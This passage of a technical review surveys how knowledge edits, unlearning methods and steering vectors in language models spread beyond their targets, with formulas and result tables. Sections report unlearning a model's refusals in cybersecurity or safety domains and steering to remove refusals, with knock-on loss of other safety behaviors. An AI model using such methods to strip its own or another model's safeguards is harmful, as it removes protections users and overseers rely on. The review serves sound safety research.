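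Shi tested this directly by replacing the intermediate representation with the one the original model forms when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy after the various fine-tuning methods from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to form that representation itself. If $h$ is the edited model's activation at the end of "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e$ the original model's activation when it reads "Japan", the added penalty is

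$$\frac{\|h-e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}.$$

A second penalty keeps the corresponding activations for three other people unchanged. Together, the two penalties define the edit's scope as giving the relation a new value for one person and keeping its old values for everyone else. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those for CaKE, which trains the model on practice questions that another language model writes for each edit.

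| Method | Two-step questions answered correctly | Facts with the same relation kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

With LEGIBLE, Llama 3 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 answered 63%, again more than the unedited models did with their original facts. LEGIBLE improved both propagation and locality, though Qwen2.5 still lost a third of the facts that had the same relation as the edited one. Each edit had its own LoRA module, so the main results don't show what happens when edits accumulate in one set of weights.

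Models edited with AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of the other facts and answered about half of the two-step questions correctly. The edits depend on the subject's name, which protects facts about other subjects but also keeps the model from using the new fact when a question only implies the subject. Accuracy on such questions, for example those that refer to Prince as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", was between 2% and 12%.

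### Why the wrong answers move

A small training step changes another answer in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, so an edit should carry over to facts with similar gradients whether or not logic connects them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea with a score they call GradSim. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, each with a question $q$ and original answer $a$, it is the cosine

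$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, the correlation between GradSim and success reached 0.85. The data formed two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may only separate the edits that worked from those that didn't.

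After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both. Side effects that follow shared words are consistent with this explanation. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, because the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradient similarities between Chinese and English were mostly near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. Qin and colleagues describe all three failures as cases of very low similarity, but negation fails because the similarity is high.

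GradSim showed no significant correlation on the questions whose answers should stay the same. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim measures ripple effects specifically. But the result fits poorly with their explanation, because aligned gradients should also predict unwanted changes.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) did find that GradSim predicts changes in unedited facts, perhaps because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Their score, CLaRE, predicts these changes better. It is the cosine between two facts' activations at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the middle layers thought to store facts. In tests of five editors on three models, CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92, and GradSim's was 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE also needs only one vector per fact, about 16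 kilobytes for Llama 3, while GradSim needs a gradient as large as the model.

CLaRE probably works well because these editing methods change matrices near that point in the network, where similar activations mean overlapping keys. The exact correlations are less certain, partly because Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to raise a correlation. For Llama 3, they also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results but 0.62 to 0.71 in a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs.

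Baser and colleagues then used CLaRE to map 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about a ninth of the collection. One cluster contained facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Such a map can help researchers choose which facts to test or protect before an edit. It cannot distinguish ripple effects from side effects, because it predicts how much an answer will change but not whether the answer should change.

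### Editing related facts together

If neither gradients nor activations reflect logical consequences, a developer can list the consequences of an edit and edit those facts too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, began by measuring five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the answers that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of the facts that should have been preserved went from right to wrong. The second figure is much worse than ROME's single-edit score on CounterFact, probably because the facts to be preserved include others about the edited subject, whose keys are nearly identical to the edited fact's.

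Their method, joint neighborhood optimization, takes a list of facts to change and a list to preserve. It chooses the values $v_i$ for all the changing facts at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\|v_i-v_j\|^2.$$

The first term pushes each value $v_i$ toward producing its new answer $o_i^*$. The second limits how far each value moves from its old one, and is stricter when $d_i$, the highest cosine between its key $k_i$ and any preserved key, is larger. The third keeps values similar when their keys are similar, with a weight $s_{ij}$ that increases as the two keys get closer, because a matrix must change a lot to return very different values for nearly identical keys. If the chosen values don't produce the intended answers, the method rejects the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values into the model with an update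 like AlphaEdit's.

On 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3, made in batches of ten, the scores were:

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| Best earlier method on each measure | 99.2 | 63.1 | 58.7 |
| Joint optimization, no refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| Joint optimization with refusals | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

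The earlier methods received the same lists of related facts, so the gain comes from planning the values jointly. Refusing 3.7% of the edits improved the other scores further, probably because a bad edit also damages facts from other edits.

Someone still has to decide what belongs on the lists. Huang and colleagues generate them with logical rules and prompts to a language model. An audit found that on average 89.7% of the lists were valid and free of conflicts. A consequence missing from the lists gets no target value, so the problem of background beliefs remains.

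Another approach is to train the model on many artificial documents that describe a world in which the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) does this for complex facts that a single sentence can't express. Without safeguards, such as a marker in front of each training document, the model's answers tend to include the new fact even when the question is unrelated to it.

### Does a prompt work better?

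A developer can also put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the fact. This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA.

It still does better in a recent comparison. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, made the same 100 RippleEdits edits with each method:

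| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 40% | 44% |
| AlphaEdit | 14% | 17% |
| ROME | 13% | 15% |
| No edit | 7% | 15% |

On Qwen, ROME did no better than the unedited model. Training gives models a lot of practice at combining a statement in their context with what they have already learned, but as Hase and colleagues point out, it doesn't teach them to work out the consequences of a few gradient steps. Even with the fact stated in their context, both models failed more than half of the test.

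The advantage also varies with the model and the question. Zhao and colleagues found that with the plain prompt, GPT-J correctly answered 67.2% of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, but Vicuna-7B only 20.6%. Adding five worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, raised these scores to 81.7% and 87.3%. But on RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with the worked examples, slightly below its 48.4% with ROME and 50.2% with MEMIT.

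Prompting has drawbacks that a weight edit avoids. The fact and any examples lengthen every prompt that needs them, which adds computation. The model may also become too cautious. With the "Imagine that" prompt, 71% of LLaMA's failures were non-answers. With thousands of edits, the system also has to find the right ones for each question. MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model and retrieves them when needed, answered 68.7% of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions on GPT-3 with one edited case in the store and 41.2% with 3,000. Zhao and colleagues' method fell only from 89.7% to 80.9%, but it may need several rounds of retrieval and checking to answer one question.

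## Does unlearning remove only what it targets?

Current unlearning methods also damage knowledge that the model should keep. The damage is usually worst for knowledge closely related to the target, and common benchmarks miss much of it.

Unlearning can violate locality by harming what the model should keep. It can also fail without violating locality, if the model stops outputting the targeted knowledge but still contains it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports this second failure in existing methods, which barely changed the parameters that encode a concept.

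### Three kinds of loss

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, sort unlearning methods into three families: gradient ascent, preference optimization and representation learning.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the cross-entropy CE, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. Unlearning raises it on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set by minimizing

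$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{forget}).$$

The second term has no lower limit, because the model can always make the forget set less probable. Training that doesn't stop in time ruins the model. Tokens to which the model assigns low probability also produce larger gradients than tokens it has learned well. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), a forget set that contains material the model has barely learned therefore causes avoidable damage to retained performance. Wybitul and colleagues used a weighted version that multiplies each token's loss by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability, to concentrate the training on what the model has learned well.

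Preference-style methods adapt a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the worse ones, which here are the answers to forget. Let $r$ be the probability of such an answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimizes the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right).$$

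NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent step for that answer multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. With $\beta=1$, it is down to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before. Plain gradient ascent lacks this factor, so it keeps pushing the probability down. Developers often add a retain term to NPO too.

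The best-known method in the third family is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations instead of output probabilities. If $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ the same activation in the original model and $u$ a random direction, the loss is

$$\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2.$$

The first term pushes activations on the forget set toward an arbitrary point, at a distance set by $c$. The second term keeps activations on the retain set where they were.

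### What the retain set leaves undefended

Unlearning an example also changes the model's answers to other examples with overlapping gradients. In all three families, the retain term limits these changes only for examples in the retain set and those similar enough to them. Wybitul and colleagues used biology as the forget set and unrelated subjects as the retain set, and they describe neighboring topics such as medicine and chemistry as "left undefended".

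Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA$^2$*, asked several unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll, but when they put a preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, it produced "This is a saaaa". They then tested this systematically by putting a WMDP example before ordinary MMLU questions and scoring only the MMLU answers. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Guessing on the MMLU questions would score about 25%.

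| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA$^2$ | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

RMU appears to change almost nothing outside its target in the MMLU column, but it looks nearly useless in the next column. A developer might not mind nonsense right after a question about pathogens, but some harmless vocabulary was enough to make the model fail the chlorophyll question.

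Ling and colleagues argue that RMU causes the problem by moving activations to a region that ordinary text never reaches, where later layers can't process them properly. Their own method, RA$^2$, instead pulls activations on the forget set toward nearby activations from the retain set. When they reversed the direction of this pull and changed little else, WMDP and MMLU scores stayed about the same, but accuracy after a WMDP example fell from 43.0 to 24.0. Even without the reversal, the model lost about a quarter of its original accuracy on these mixed prompts.

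Unlearning can also damage answers to plain questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took keywords from the forget set, wrote harmless questions about them and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. No answers got the lowest grade before unlearning, but 45.7% did after RMU, usually because they were gibberish or incomplete. The model's MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points. With three other methods, applied to a different forget set, between 31.7% and 75.2% of the answers got the lowest grade.

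Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions that the unlearned models couldn't answer. Up to 98.7% of the questions it found got the lowest grade. These failures exist well away from the forget set, where a fixed benchmark wouldn't cover them. The percentage doesn't estimate how often users would see such failures, because the model was trained to find them.

Ko and colleagues tried to fix these failures by adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again. Over three rounds with a gradient-ascent method, the share of keyword questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and then to 27.6%, although 100 of the 161 questions were in the retain set in every round. After each round, a new search found questions on which the model failed almost completely.

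Unlearning preserves neighboring knowledge slightly better when the retain data is closer to the target. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), two methods averaged 0.58 and 0.62 on neighboring knowledge when the retain data was about the target's neighbors, and 0.56 and 0.60 when it was generic Wikipedia text.

### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured damage at increasing distance from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by meaning and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set and measured perplexity on the set itself, on other passages about the same topic and on passages about the other nine topics. In every combination of two models and three methods, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the same topic and smallest, but still present, on the other topics.

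For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Su and colleagues define the damage ratio as the logarithm of the perplexity increase on other text, divided by the same logarithm for the forget set. A ratio of 0 means perfectly selective unlearning, and 1 means that perplexity rose as much on the other text as on the target. The averages in the table give a ratio of about 0.78 for text on the same topic and 0.52 for text on other topics. Accuracy fell by about nine points on the target and three on unrelated topics, which is a large side effect for that much unlearning.

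This is close to a worst case, because the gradient ascent had no retain term. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target tokens), did much less damage. But they also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

The damage also depended on which passages were in the forget set, so Su and colleagues tried to predict it before unlearning. Their predictor uses only properties of the two texts, such as length, variety and the distance between their average embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), so it needs no gradients or unlearned model. On topics left out of its training, the best predictor for each combination explained between 53% and 87% of the variance in the damage ratio. The embedding distance was the strongest single feature.

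It is less clear how well the predictor ranks risky cases. The main results give rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, but a later control experiment on Llama gives only 0.54 for the same method under what should be the same test. Even at 0.54, the predictor would help a developer decide which knowledge to check first, but it would not justify skipping the check.

Similarity in meaning only roughly predicts which untargeted knowledge unlearning will damage. *PrivUn* (2026) found that unlearning some people's personal data also affected related personal data, but the effect did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. The effects of editing a fact don't closely match its logical implications either.

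### Compared with a model that never saw the data

Comparing an unlearned model with the original overstates the damage if some of the loss was unavoidable. A model that never saw the forget set might also know a little less about neighboring topics. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. They call unnecessary damage near the forget set "localized collateral forgetting." Their experiments use image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain.

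They start with linear regression, where one can follow gradient ascent exactly. Let $x_f$ be the deleted example, $e_f$ the model's initial error on it and $\eta$ the step size. Each step multiplies that error by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. After $T$ steps, the prediction for another example $x_q$ has moved by

$$\frac{x_q^\top x_f}{x_f^\top x_f}\Big[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1\Big]\,e_f.$$

The fraction is the same overlap that determines the side effects of a rank-one edit, and the bracket grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected increase in squared error over retraining is proportional to the square of the overlap, apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows.

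They trace the damage to training targets that conflict with what a retrained model would output. One experiment deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A model retrained without those pictures still recognized 47.4% of them as couches, because it had learned from the other half. Unlearning with random labels instead trains the model to label the deleted couches randomly, which also affects how it labels similar pictures. Gradient ascent has a related problem, since it pushes the model away from the right answer regardless of what a retrained model would output.

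| Accuracy | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained pictures | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 97.4% |
| New pictures of couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 43.0% |

After gradient ascent, overall accuracy on retained pictures was only 1.3 points lower than after retraining, but the model got a third of the retained couches wrong. The last column shows Dolgova and Stich's proposed remedy. They train a small classifier on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions on the deleted pictures as targets. When they trained the classifier on randomly chosen pictures instead, it recognized almost none of the deleted couches and so gave the wrong targets.

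More training on the retain set doesn't fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in an idealized logistic regression with random labels, training on all the retained data can restore agreement, on every retained example, with a model retrained without the deleted data. The two models can still give different answers to a new input that overlaps with the deleted ones. The same limit applies to any finite list of protected inputs.

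The theory doesn't cover language models, but they show the same pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples lose more quality the closer they are to the forget set in the model's representation space, and proposes sampling the closer ones more often during unlearning. RMU's random destination is arguably another target that conflicts with retraining. Ling and colleagues compared unlearned models' answers with those of a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. On harmless questions that followed a WMDP example, RA$^2$ produced answers closer to that model's than the other unlearning methods did.

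### Does it help to find the knowledge first?

If a model stored the target knowledge in a few weights, changing only those weights might leave everything else unchanged. Lee and colleagues tested this with knowledge whose location they had chosen. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts about fictitious authors, first the facts to retain and then the facts to forget. In the second stage, they changed only a random 10% of the MLPs' output vectors. They then unlearned the facts to forget twice, once by changing the same 10% and once by changing a different random 10%.

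Targeting the right region gave no measurable advantage over targeting the wrong one. Lee and colleagues scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, where higher is better. With NPO on Llama 3.1, the right region scored 0.619 and the wrong one 0.625. The difference was not significant for any of the four methods on either model. Apparently, changes in one part of a model can offset what is stored in another, just as ROME can override a fact by editing layers where causal tracing doesn't find it. Lee and colleagues also tested three existing methods for locating knowledge, and all three gave a worse trade-off than choosing vectors at random.

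Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal data of invented people, confining each group's data to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the weights that held the forget set more than the other weights, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. The model forgot the targeted data well but lost some general ability. Simple gradient ascent with a retain term, restricted to the correct weights, scored 0.915. It removed the targeted data about as well as SimNPO and better preserved general ability and knowledge of the retained people.

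The two results are compatible. LACUNA stored data about the people to forget and the people to retain in different weights, so a method that changed only the first group's weights could hardly overwrite the second group's data. Lee and colleagues had trained the retained facts into all the weights, including the region they later used for the facts to forget. An ordinary model is probably more like their setup. LACUNA also mainly compares different methods, so it doesn't separate the benefit of changing the right weights from the benefit of changing fewer weights.

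In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) select weights by testing which parts of the model affect its answers to hazardous questions. On Qwen3-8B, changing the top 1% of weights lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general performance. Changing 5% lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 38.8%, and kept 91.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4%. The smaller change clearly did less damage here, but the same doubt remains about whether the location of the weights mattered, which changing a random 1% would test.

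How the model stores the target relative to other knowledge matters more clearly, as Wybitul and colleagues showed by varying entanglement during training.

### Unlearning refusals in one domain

Unlearning can remove a behavior as well as knowledge. A company that builds a tool for security researchers might want a model to stop refusing questions about cybersecurity but keep refusing other harmful requests. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried this by using a model's own refusals in one domain as the forget set for NPO. They then measured how often the model refused prompts in seven domains, including "Safety", a category of harmful requests drawn from public safety benchmarks.

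| Refusal rate (%) | Mistral-7B: original | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |

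Unlearning cybersecurity refusals was fairly selective, except that Mistral also refused far fewer safety prompts. Unlearning safety refusals wasn't selective. In Mistral, it reduced cybersecurity and bias refusals by 57 percentage points each, about as much as the safety refusals it targeted. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.1 points in these runs, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the model whose scores had barely dropped.

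They call the result emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. The models refused fewer requests in other domains, which is a narrower change than the broadly harmful behavior the term usually describes. The boundary between domains is also debatable. Cybersecurity and safety prompts both ask for help with something harmful, so some spread between them is unsurprising. The change on the bias prompts, which concern religion, is more clearly unwanted.

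Mushtaq and colleagues then added refusals from the other domains as a retain set, which only partly protected those domains. After safety unlearning, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, but its bias refusals recovered only to 56.5%. Qwen's refusals recovered to 55% for cybersecurity and 70% for bias.

The spread across domains roughly matched how similar the domains were inside the original model. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with those of all the other domains. Two unlearned domains are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the model's refusals in different domains partly depend on the same representations.

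## Does a steering vector change only the behavior it is named for?

Steering one behavior usually changes many others, and some of those changes weaken a model's safety. Making two steering vectors orthogonal doesn't reliably prevent one from affecting the other's behavior, because later layers can still link the two.

### Making and applying the vector

The usual recipe is simple. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including talking like a pirate, being extraverted and deceiving the user. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for neutral or opposite behavior, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They then recorded the model's activations $h$ at layer 15 and took the difference between the two averages:

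$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with the behavior}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without it}}).$$

To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the chosen layer, often at every token of the prompt and the response:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the behavior more, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses it.

The shift is the same for every input, so a vector meant to shorten replies to customer complaints also shortens an explanation of how to take a medicine. Every input is in effect a target input, so the main question about locality is whether the vector also changes other behaviors.

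A steering vector may also change other behaviors because of how it is computed. Its name comes from the prompts, but the difference between the averages contains everything that differed between the two sets of examples. If the thorough answers were also longer and more formal than the others, a "thoroughness" vector will probably contain some length and formality.

Strong steering can also damage the text. Bas and Novak found that as $\alpha$ increased, the intended trait became stronger up to a moderate value and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. On a scale of 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Prompting for the same behaviors gave about 80 and 88. The steering averages probably include strengths well past the best one, so a developer who chose the strength carefully could expect less damage.

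### Sixty-seven behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affects all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors range from conciseness and empathy to detecting harmful intent. To keep broken text from distorting the results, they limited each vector to strengths at which the model still wrote normally.

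They used 96 prompts of six kinds, such as coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector and prompt, they generated four responses at each of five strengths, or about 128,000 responses per model ($67 \times 96 \times 20$). A separate language model then scored every response on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

For each pair of behaviors, Ong and colleagues fitted a line relating the score for one to the strength of steering toward the other. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and tested whether the average differed from zero, correcting for the thousands of tests. They kept only vectors that reliably changed the behavior they were named for, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models.

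Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control covered only six combinations and one random seed, but the gap is so large that the side effects are unlikely to come from disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction.

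Not all of these changes are unwanted. A more thorough model should give fewer minimal answers, much as editing a fact should change answers that depend on it. But the behaviors' definitions don't explain most of the pattern. Pairs of behaviors that almost never occur together in ordinary responses made up about the same share of the significant effects as they did of all pairs.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the vectors' effects. It ranges from short, punchy answers to answers in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and explains in steps. Many vectors with different names therefore partly control how much the model elaborates. The scoring model's bias toward longer answers doesn't seem to be the reason, because the pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length.

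Correcting for elaboration alone wouldn't remove the side effects, since roughly half of the significant ones lay mostly outside this pattern. The same was true of most effects on core safety behaviors in the two Gemma models.

How well the scores match human judgment is less certain. A second language model ranked responses very similarly to the scoring model (a rank correlation of 0.93), but one of the researchers rated 15 behaviors without seeing the scores and agreed closely with the scoring model on only four. The evidence that steering changes many behaviors at once is therefore stronger than the evidence about which ones change.

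### Why similar vectors don't predict side effects

In the study by Ong and colleagues, the cosine between the vectors for two behaviors only weakly predicted whether steering toward one would change the other. It explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects in the three models. Developers often use this cosine as a safety check, expecting a value near zero to mean that steering will leave the other behavior, such as refusal, unchanged. The best of five variants for each model explained between 19% and 23% of the variance, but the best variant differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction had almost no relation to its overall effect on refusals.

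One reason is that side effects are not symmetric. When two behaviors significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No similarity measure can predict both effects, because it gives a pair of behaviors the same score in either order.

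This asymmetry only partly explains why the cosine fails. A symmetric measure can still predict one of the two signs correctly in each pair with opposite signs, so among behaviors that affect each other it could in principle get 87% to 91% of the signs right.

A more basic problem is that the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that measures it. In an invented two-dimensional example, let the steering vector for thoroughness be $(1,0)$ and the one for disclosing uncertainty be $(0,1)$. Suppose a response's thoroughness is the activation's inner product with the readout direction $(1,-1)$, and its disclosed uncertainty is the activation's inner product with $(1,1)$.

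| Steering vector | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty, (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

The two steering vectors are perpendicular, and each changes its own behavior as intended. But each also changes the other behavior by the same amount, and these side effects have opposite signs. To steer thoroughness alone, a developer would have to make its vector perpendicular to the readout direction for uncertainty, $(1,1)$, rather than to the steering vector for uncertainty. The resulting vector, $(0.5,-0.5)$, raises thoroughness by 1 and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

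### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this distinction. They used only ordinary, unsteered responses, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model:

1. For each behavior $j$, fit a readout direction $r_j$ that predicts its score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier.
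3. For a steering vector $v_i$, predict the effect on behavior $j$ as the inner product

$$\langle Wv_i,\ r_j\rangle.$$

Multiplying the added vector $v_i$ by $W$ estimates what it has become by the later layer, and taking the inner product with $r_j$ estimates how much of behavior $j$ it then contains. Swapping the two behaviors gives $\langle Wv_j, r_i\rangle$, which can differ in size and sign.

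Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviors whose measured side effects they had held back. For the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

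The forecast had a clearer advantage over the cosine in ranking all the effects. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. That is still weak, since repeated measurements would correlate with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9. The forecast also works for behaviors with no effective steering vector, because it needs only a readout direction for them.

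The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behavior is affected. Some behaviors change under almost any steering. A developer who has already measured several vectors can identify the largest effects better from each behavior's average sensitivity than from the forecast.

Most of the remaining error came from the readout directions. Replacing $Wv_i$ with the actual shift that steering caused at the later layer barely improved the predictions. But when Ong and colleagues fitted the readout directions to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The directions that best detect a behavior in ordinary text apparently differ from those that best predict how steering changes it, so it is hard to know in advance which direction a vector should avoid.

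### Side effects on safety

Steering a model to change one behavior can also change others that matter for safety. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce false statements (hallucinations) or reduce bias. Of the five methods they compared, three add a vector to the activations, and two remove the activation's component along the vector or reset it to a baseline.

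To measure side effects, they took all $n$ test sets that did not concern the steered behavior and compared the score $y_d$ before steering with the score $y_d'$ after it:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y_d'-y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling. Siu and colleagues call this measure entanglement, although it measures side effects and not the shared representations that may cause them. They suggest superposition as the cause but present this only as a hypothesis. (Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, likewise report strong interference between features with unrelated meanings, and find that it recurs across models.)

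| Behavior tested | After removing refusals | After reducing hallucination | After reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, such as flattery | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The numbers are percentage points, combined over the five methods and three models. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen almost no side effects. The combined figures for removing refusals probably understate the effects of successful steering, because the three methods that add a vector hardly reduced refusals. Changes in individual cases were much larger, with social behaviors worsening by up to 76% and steering against hallucination shifting political answers by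 up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the case.

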